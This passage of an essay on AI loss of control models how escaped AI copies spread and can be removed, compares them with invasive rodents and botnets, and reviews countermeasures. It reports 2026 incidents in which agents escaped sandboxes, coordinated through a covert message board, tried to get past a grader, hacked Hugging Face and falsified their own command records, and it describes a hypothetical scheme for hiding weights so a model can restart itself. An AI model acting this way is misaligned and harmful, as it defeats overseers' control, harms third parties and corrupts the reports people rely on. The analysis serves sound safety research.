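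To find that chance, let x be the probability that one copy and all its descendants disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). Removal ends the line. Copying leaves two copies, and both of their lines have to end, which happens with probability x². Therefore

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = d/b. When b is larger than d, the chance that one copy's line ends is the smaller solution, d/b. If n copies spread and disappear independently, the chance that all their lines end is (d/b)ⁿ.

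| d/b | 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 8% |

If defenders remove copies at 80 percent of the rate at which the copies spread, a single copy will probably die out, ten copies probably won't, and fifty have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of dying out.

If each copy makes about one more per day and nobody interferes, a single copy grows to an average of ten after 2.3 days and fifty after 3.9. Early growth is erratic, so some populations would still be small by then. But defenders who waited 3.9 days and then removed copies at the 80 percent rate would have about a 7 percent chance of removing them all, compared with 80 percent if they had started at once.

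Defenders whose removal rate only matches the copying rate will eventually remove every copy, but this may take a long time. With 100 copies and both rates at one per copy per day, it would take 144 days to reach an even chance that all the copies were gone. Doubling the removal rate would cut this to a little over four days.

For d to match b, the average copy must last no longer than it takes to make another. The copies in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes each, so defenders would have less than an hour to remove one, or somewhat longer if many copying attempts failed. They would have three to six days against the larger of Anthropic's two models on television boxes.

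### Stored copies and copies that adapt

In the birth-death model, a population that falls to zero stays there. But anyone who has kept the AI's weights on a disk can run it again, and each restart gives it another chance to spread. With d/b at 0.8, one restarted copy has a 20 percent chance of founding a lasting population. After ten restarts, the chance that at least one has done so is 89 percent. To prevent this, defenders would have to keep d above b for as long as a stored copy might exist and be worth running.

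*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that a capable system might arrange its own restart. It could hide pieces of its weights on many household devices and leave behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports showed that the emergency was over, the program would restart the model with a prewritten prompt. The model might run very slowly, but it would have information about why its first attempt failed. This scenario is hypothetical and requires access to a great many devices. The surest protection against it would be to leave the shutdown in place or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do either.

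The removal rate may also fall during the campaign as the surviving copies change how they hide. Suppose d starts at 1.2 times b, and defenders reduce a thousand copies to ten. If the survivors then find a hiding place that lowers d to 0.8 times b, they have an 89 percent chance of recovering.

Other simplifications favour the copies. The formula lets them multiply without limit, although they would run out of suitable hardware. It also treats them as independent, but copies that break in through the same software flaw would all stop spreading if the owners of vulnerable machines patched it.

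### Escaped animals that bred

The coypu is a large South American water rodent that people brought to Europe for its fur. *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) describes two colonies that escaped coypus established in England. One, at a sewage works near Slough, disappeared in 1956 without any known attempt to control it. The other, which probably came from three farms near Norwich, kept growing. In WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals*, someone who later worked on the problem recalled that East Anglia might have had 200,000 coypus by the early 1960s.

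Trappers caught 40,000 between 1962 and 1965. But this period included the coldest winter for 200 years, and at the time nobody could tell whether the cold or the trapping had reduced the population. In 1981 there were still about 6,000 adults.

A second campaign began that year, with 24 trappers. Scientists had used carcasses and trapping records to estimate the population and model its growth. A trial on 30 kilometres of river had shown that cage traps alone could clear an area. Success would put the trappers out of work, so the organisers offered them a bonus of up to three years' pay if they finished within six years. The trappers found that traps on rafts were 50 percent more effective than traps on land, and several cold winters also helped.

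*The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016) gives the total catch as 34,822. The agriculture minister put the population at over 10,000, so most of the trapped coypus had probably been born during the campaign. He ended it in January 1989 but told Parliament that nobody could be certain the coypu was extinct in Britain (Hansard, 1989). That November, after a report from the public, searchers confirmed a coypu near Feltwell, and they later caught one old adult about four miles away. According to *A success story*, nobody has confirmed a wild coypu since 1989, and the eradication cost about £2.5 million.

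Muskrats, a smaller water rodent, were easier to eradicate. Parliament banned people from keeping them in 1932, when Britain already had four wild populations. Trappers had removed them all by 1937, catching 4,388 by Baker's count. The Last Word on Nothing's *The Ungovernable Rodent* (2020) cites later research suggesting that Britain was poor muskrat habitat, though journalists had called the animal's presence "probably eternal".

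A campaign against American mink from 1964 to 1969 failed. The mink had spread over 184,000 square kilometres, nearly ten times the area the coypus occupied, but the campaign had only 77 trapper-years, compared with 192 for the coypus. More mink could also still escape from farms, which were the closest equivalent to stored copies of an AI. The ban on keeping muskrats had removed that source for muskrats.

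In the 11 successful campaigns with data on labour, Robertson and colleagues found that the size of the area accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in effort (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the number of animals did not significantly improve the estimate. In Devon, it took eight years of staff time to deal with six known porcupines, including the offspring of an escaped pair, because their tracks and other signs covered 280 square kilometres. Similarly, a hundred copies of an AI with one cloud company might be easier to suppress than ten in different countries.

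A high number of removals does not show that a campaign is working. Italy removed 220,688 coypus from 1995 to 2000, more than six times as many as the second English campaign, but not quickly enough to stop their spread, so it had to keep paying. *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication* (Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues, 2007) puts the cost of control and damage at €14 million over those six years, compared with €5 million for 11 years of work in East Anglia.

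The African honeybees that escaped in Brazil were much harder to stop. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queens from Africa to a research station in São Paulo state, hoping to breed bees that produced more honey in the tropics. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, his hives had grids to keep the queens in. A local beekeeper removed the grids in October 1957, and 26 queens left with small swarms. Counting each swarm as one copy, if d/b had been 0.8, the chance of all 26 lines dying out would have been about 0.3 percent.

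The bees' descendants reached Mexico in 1986, and *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* gives their present range as northern Argentina to the central and southern United States. They also mated with Brazil's European honeybees, so there was soon no separate African population to remove. The European bees had been in Brazil for more than a century without spreading far from where people introduced them. *Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* attributes the Africanized bees' success to, among other things, reproducing faster, swarming often and being less selective about nest sites. Cold winters may limit them. *Range and Frequency of Africanized Honey Bees in California (USA)* gives their fastest rate of spread as 300 to 500 kilometres a year but found that they had spread more slowly in California.

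An escaped model could resemble either the rodents or the bees, depending on the hardware it needs. Coypus and muskrats live in and around water, so trappers knew where to look. A frontier model needs powerful chips, most of which are in data centres, so defenders would also have a limited number of places to search. A small model that can run on household devices would have a much larger habitat, as the bees did. Gruetzemacher draws a similar contrast between a capable system that has just escaped and still depends on identifiable hardware, and a swarm of weaker agents on cloud servers and consumer devices. Even the frontier model would be harder to suppress than coypus, because it could copy itself in hours and people could store it for years.

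### Two botnets

Botnets are a closer comparison, because they are software and their operators try to evade removal. In March 2011 Microsoft and the US Marshals Service seized servers that controlled Rustock, a botnet of about a million computers that sent spam. Infected machines could check other internet addresses for new orders, so Microsoft also worked with China's computer emergency team to block the registration in China of addresses that Rustock might have used. The malware remained on many machines for months, but its operators had lost control of them, and Rustock did not return.

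In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than a million computers. That April they used its own update system to delete the malware from infected machines. In November 2021 a new version began to spread with help from another botnet, TrickBot. The authorities had removed many running copies, but Emotet's operators still had the code and a partner's network to distribute it.

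Both takedowns relied on infected machines getting their commands from a small number of servers. An agent that uses a stolen key to access somebody else's model has a similar weakness. A model running its own weights needs no such server, so defenders would have to deal with each copy or the hardware it runs on.

### Drastic measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had spread around the world, and found serious problems with all of them.

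One option was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding weakens it by a factor of ten. Nobody could know how much equipment would fail until the weapons were used. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse might also harm the people fighting the AI more than it harms the AI.

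Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet, which has no central switch. Stopping the large network companies from directing traffic would require control of many firms outside the United States. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might be an easier target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. But an AI could bypass the system by using numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still work.

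In the birth-death model, an internet shutdown lowers the birth rate b but does not raise the death rate d. Existing copies would remain on their machines, and the people trying to remove them would have to coordinate without the internet.

Vermeer's last option was to send other AI tools after the escaped one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than his other options, but they are still speculative. A hunter might need a lot of independence to defeat an opponent that adapts, and controls strict enough to keep it safe might make it too weak. Its important advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while its opponent would have to steal computing power from one machine after another.

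His analysis assumes that the AI has already spread, or soon will, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It is therefore good evidence that a late response would be difficult, but weak evidence about what defenders could do against a few copies. He expects other measures to work better than a pulse where defenders can identify specific targets.

### Knowing what to fight

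Before a government can use any of these measures, it has to know it is dealing with an escaped AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a 2025 RAND exercise that tested this. In each of four runs, participants played senior American officials responding to a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible.

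This mattered because the best responses were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, the players wanted to prevent it from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

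The players didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack until the second half, set a week later, when the agents had spread around the world. Many of them thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. A population that doubled daily would grow 128-fold in that week. The exercise shows how defenders could lose the days when removal would be easiest because they are uncertain who the attacker is. It can't show how quickly real agents would spread, because RAND decided in advance how far the agents would get.

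RAND's report on emergency preparedness finds that developers' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, which could also delay removal. The report recommends that developers agree on how to escalate an incident and practise doing so, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. These preparations could allow defenders to start removing copies while there were fewer of them.

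### Resilience and narrower steps

Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and wants governments to prepare so that control can be regained in more cases. Power plants, for example, could have physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack cannot bypass. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation.

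He also wants societies to prepare for the harm that shutting down networks or power would cause. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people would still have food and medicine. He considers such preparations politically easier than slowing AI development. But he notes that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, which suggests that the preparations may not be very easy.

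This kind of resilience reduces the damage a copy can do, so it helps even if nobody knows how many copies exist. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a response to another RAND paper, argues that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against people who misused one. It adds that they would even remove the existential danger from openly released models, but nobody has shown that such defences are possible.

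Simpler steps may be enough when an escape is small. A cloud company that finds stolen weights on a rented server can close the account, and stricter checks on new customers make it harder for other copies to rent servers. For agents that run on stolen access keys, revoking the keys may be enough.

| Measure | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke stolen keys | Stops agents that depend on them | Does not stop a copy with its own weights and chips |
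| Close hosting accounts | Raises d on rented hardware | Misses private, hijacked and uncooperative foreign machines |
| Patch the flaw that copies exploit | Lowers b | Copies may find another flaw |
| Shut down the internet | Lowers b | Leaves existing copies in place and disrupts essential services |
| Use hunter/killer AI | Raises d | May be too weak or escape control |
| Set off an electromagnetic pulse | Could remove many copies at once | Uncertain effect, enormous damage and a risk of nuclear war |
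| Build resilience | Reduces the harm from copies at large | Does not remove them |

Less damaging measures can be used earlier. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should use the more drastic kinds of containment only when the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. Under that rule, a government would shut down the internet only after an escape had already done enormous damage, and by then there might be far more than fifty copies. Wrongly suspending a hosting account may set a customer back by a day's work, so a hosting company can act on suspicion, while there may be only one copy to remove.

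## What the AI breakouts of 2026 taught

According to the fourth line of the argument, people containing capable AI can neither survive escapes nor collect them for study. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments several times. Their developers survived every publicly known case and studied the largest one closely. Taken literally, the fourth line is false for the systems of 2026. How much these cases weaken the argument depends on how the developers discovered the escapes, whether their repairs held, and what kind of escape the repairs addressed.

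### The test

The largest breakout began during a routine test. In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, according to its technical report on the incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI offers to customers. The other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers.

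The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal service that kept copies of public packages. The agents got out through that service, which could reach the internet.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Some agents had enough computing time to run for days, and they rarely gave up.

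### Warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signals, which the technical report dates. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant it was.

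On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service, and this time investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw, revoked a password that many agents had shared, and built a fresh copy of the service. Testing resumed on 7 July.

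Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. They used a different weakness this time, and by that afternoon they also had a new message board.

The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model had gone through part of its training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended routes, and that the agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some of what they had learned was probably in the weights, where erasing messages could not remove it, so every new instance would have started with it.

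### The attack

By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

The agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and submitting those flags would have given them full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their records and reject a flag they had not earned. They spent most of the following days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

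The agents looked for clues about the grader on Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset. The next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

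METR estimates that more than 90 percent of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, although agents often recognised that it was outside their task. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits METR's finding that the agents' main aim was to pass the test.

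### Who noticed, and how the attack ended

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack had mostly subsided by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so if its systems stopped those agents, they weren't responding to the attack. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's machine they had taken over.

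Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says that before the announcement, OpenAI apparently had no idea its agents had hacked another company.

A break-in on its own network finally alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine that the package service ran on. Some of the agents active that day came from a third model in a separate test. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator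 rights. The breakout could therefore continue after the agents that began it had stopped.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so the two companies were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI said so publicly the next day. The alert had come 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and OpenAI had discovered the link nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have ended its agents' part in it at any point by stopping the test.

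### What outsiders could find out

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, working with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. From these, METR could often see which agent had an idea, which others took it up, and what reasons they wrote down. Prison investigators rarely have evidence this good. Mountbatten, for example, never learned who had helped George Blake over the wall.

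The outsiders also improved the explanation of why the attack happened. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about the grader. This difference affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would have done little to stop agents that already had their flags.

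METR's evidence had weaknesses that a prison inquiry wouldn't face. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this but could not rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

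Nobody could question the research model that was mainly responsible. New Zealand's prison staff interview every recaptured prisoner, but OpenAI had encrypted the model and closed off access to it, so METR could study only what it had already written. Although OpenAI had full custody of the model, the investigators could not test how it would behave if the task were slightly different.

OpenAI also decided what METR could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. METR's remit excluded the earlier training incidents, the break-in on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal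 that was important to the conclusions. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models for the work. METR says it worried while drafting that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes. The commenter added that if companies would not grant it, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. Mountbatten's terms of reference were narrow too, but a minister rather than the governor of Wormwood Scrubs had set them. METR also wants more access next time. It has asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges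 independent root-cause investigations*.

### Did any weights leave?

The agents probably did not copy a model's weights to an outside computer, but the reports of August 2026 do not prove this. OpenAI's technical report describes what the agents took from Hugging Face and which of OpenAI's own secrets they read, and it does not mention theft of weights. It also does not state that OpenAI searched for an outside copy and found none. It says that OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July, and later moved them to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a quarantine. These measures would not affect a usable copy on somebody else's computer.

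METR's work can't serve as an independent check because its remit excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July, including the days when agents got furthest into OpenAI's own systems.

There are good reasons to think the weights stayed where they were. The cluster that agents took over on 19 July supported the virtual machines for OpenAI's tests, and developers normally keep weights on separate, better-guarded servers. The largest stolen file that OpenAI's report describes was also only 731 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model would typically be around 2,700 times as large. Finally, both reports describe agents preoccupied with passing a test, and a copy of their own weights on another computer would not have helped them pass it.

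These reasons make a theft unlikely but do not rule it out. The 956 secrets that agents read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Agents had also practised falsifying their own records, and METR could not rule out that someone had altered the message board on 19 July. Logs from the affected systems are therefore weaker evidence than usual.

An independent examiner could start by checking whether anything the agents controlled, or any secret they read, gave access to the servers that store weights. If nothing did, that would nearly rule out the agents having copied the weights. Otherwise, the examiner would need the access records of those servers and the volume of data that left them, taken from equipment the agents could not have reached. Weights are large files, so a copy should show up in the totals even if somebody had deleted the entry for the transfer, unless it left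 slowly and in small pieces.

This is roughly what people wanted when they demanded that OpenAI show independent experts that no copy was at large. The August reports did not meet that demand. It is reasonable even to people who think a theft very unlikely, since OpenAI had not expected its agents to get onto the internet either. The examiner should also look for harnesses running on stolen access, since in July the agents had use of an outside storage account and a hijacked machine, both natural places to leave one.

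### The other breakouts

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Stopping the model would not have removed the package. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

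The UK AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour in simulation. It gave an early version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, a cyber task with the filters off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside the task by tampering with software that others would install (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. A repair that is good enough for one model may therefore be tested much harder by its successor.

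On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed American government websites during the summer. The agent got past the filter even though OpenAI had been tightening its agents' access to the internet for two months.

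### What the developers changed

OpenAI's first repairs, in early July, dealt with the particular flaw and the shared password. It later made broader changes, removing the package service from the research environment and requiring stronger sandboxes. The riskiest work got two separate layers of network controls, so that one undiscovered flaw would no longer be enough for an agent to get out. OpenAI also began training models to stop and report a task that seems impossible, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. If the training works, fewer agents will try to get out. New Zealand's prisons also try to reduce escape attempts, by holding prisoners near their families.

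The most important change may be in monitoring. OpenAI now uses other software to monitor the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, even a pause an hour after the alert would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 27 June, staff who wanted the test to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false.

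OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring for this behaviour, so the incident is not a fair test of how well the monitors would detect a new one. Learmont's finding about the geophones at Parkhurst has the same weakness, because he already knew how those prisoners had escaped.

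| Breakout | Delay before discovery | Who discovered it | Could the developer end it? | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board, May | About two weeks | An internal team | Yes | No effective repair before July |
| Administrator access at OpenAI, 26 June | One day for the first alert, nine for the full extent | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | Yes | Flaw blocked, service rebuilt |
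| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Apparently under a day at Hugging Face, nine days at OpenAI | Hugging Face | Yes, once it knew | Stronger sandboxes, monitoring and rules on when to stop |
| Break-in on OpenAI's own network, 13 to 19 July | Up to six days | OpenAI's monitoring | Yes | Tests stopped, cluster rebuilt, some training paused |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Disclosed up to about three months later | Made public by Anthropic | The models yes, installed packages no | Outside cyber tests halted, riskier training paused |
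| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | At most five days | Made public by OpenAI | Yes | Run stopped, wider pause |

Anthropic announced the changes in its row in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### A warning shot or growing pains

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It meant that the attack showed capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. It added that models were approaching a level of ability that "could allow for real loss of control". On this reading, the attack was useful because it frightened people while the damage was still limited. OpenAI acted as if it believed this, pausing some training, keeping its largest planned run on hold and moving staff to security work, at what it described as significant cost.

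The technical report that OpenAI published the same day also supports a calmer reading. It attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents combined. It says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" of computer intrusion, and that established defenses such as separating systems and limiting access matter as much as ever. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune he was "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded, because developers increasingly build agents to work together. On this view, a young industry ran dangerous tests in a badly separated environment, with harmful results, and is now adopting precautions that other industries already take.

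The growing-pains reading is right that most of the failures had ordinary causes, such as a shared password, an ignored alarm and a team that did not pass on what it had seen. Clinton and Parkhurst had similar failures. There are also many cases to learn from. According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

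By late September there was little sign that containment was improving with experience, as it should if the earlier failures were growing pains. OpenAI's July repair failed in less than two days, and its broader repairs did not prevent the September incident. Breakouts may have been discovered faster, but the dates are too few and too imprecise to show a trend. OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, but it made its large changes only after its agents had attacked another company, just as the Home Office had waited until a famous spy escaped.

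The record therefore refutes the fourth line for breakouts, which developers have survived and slowly learned from. It provides very little evidence about weight exfiltration, because in every known case the developer still held the weights and could stop the agents that used them. Even so, some effects could not be undone. Agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets, and nobody can be certain who downloaded it before the company took it down.

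## Whether tests can replace learning from real escapes

Developers learned from the breakouts of 2026 because they could still stop the agents afterwards. If a model ever escapes and nobody can stop it, everything its developers knew about preventing the escape will have come from tests and the failures of weaker models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), have long disagreed about how much such evidence is worth.

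### The dispute over the first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent AI, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. In one of his examples, an AI escapes onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. He expects researchers would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

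Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems provide a lot of information, but he doubted it would be enough. Nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so whatever it learns in safe conditions has to hold in dangerous ones. Some problems, such as an AI that behaves well only to deceive its operators, may not appear in weaker systems at all, or may come back after a patch. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, he reasoned, about half of them will first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked outside the laboratory.

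Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the same argument in terms of Before and After in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online companion, explains that an AI Before cannot kill everyone and does not see a realistic chance to, while an AI After does see one. They compare testing an AI Before to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would make a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. A developer could trick a weak AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, but would then be studying an AI gullible enough to fall for the trick.

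Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there would be a first critical try, but said Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expected to learn a lot, because researchers can already build and study small models of alignment failures. He also saw no reason why AI would have to make a drastic jump in intelligence, since developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases. He thought researchers could study deception in advance too, and that solving it would let them go on to study the problems hidden behind it. Those problems would hardly matter if they failed to solve deception, because everyone would be dead.

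A reply in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* addresses the point about gradual progress: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." However slowly AI improves, at some point it becomes able to overpower the people controlling it, and tests before then can only involve AIs that lack this ability.

Yudkowsky denied in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that he had ever said people could learn nothing beforehand. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in 1992. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, chambers that imitated space, and an excellent grasp of the physics. They lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past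 a valve, built up for eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. What NASA learned from the earlier probes may have kept the mission from failing much sooner, but it didn't prevent this failure.

The two sides agree that there will be a critical try and that people can prepare for it, but they disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who commented on the 2026 essay, called this a quantitative disagreement that the essay did nothing to settle. In his view, the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of ability depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones.

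Marks is right that the essay does not settle whether tests can replace learning from real escapes. The loss of the Mars Observer shows that careful preparation can fail, but not how often. Another commenter asked whether safety staff at the leading companies learn a lot from one model to the next. For confinement, researchers could measure this by repairing a sandbox after one model escapes it, then counting how often the next model gets past the repair.

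The dispute is mostly about what an AI wants, but confinement also depends on cables, chips and walls. Facts about these probably carry over better from weaker models to smarter ones. An upload cap, for example, slows the copying of a large file however intelligent the model is. A smarter model might compress the file or get around the cap, but engineers can look for both without knowing what the model wants. Facts about human guards carry over less well. Yudkowsky thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing text for people to read. Nobody can measure how persuasive such an AI would be by testing a weaker one.

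Christiano also conceded that companies may not have to solve alignment until it is too late. Failures usually force people to solve technical problems, but companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. If Anyone Builds It claims that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. George Blake's prison escape mattered less for what it taught officials than for embarrassing them into acting. A company can learn about a danger from a test without being embarrassed, and may then do nothing about it.

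### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs a confined model n times and it never escapes. If the true chance of escape in each run is p, the chance of n runs without an escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the largest p compatible with this record is the one that makes that chance 5 percent. For large n, this value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

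To support a claim that a model escapes less than once in 10,000 runs, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without an escape. A single escape raises the required number of runs to about 47,000, even if the developer ignores what the escape revealed.

| Claimed escape rate | Runs needed with no escape | Runs needed with one escape | Runs needed with no recorded escape, if half go unnoticed |
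|---|---|---|---|
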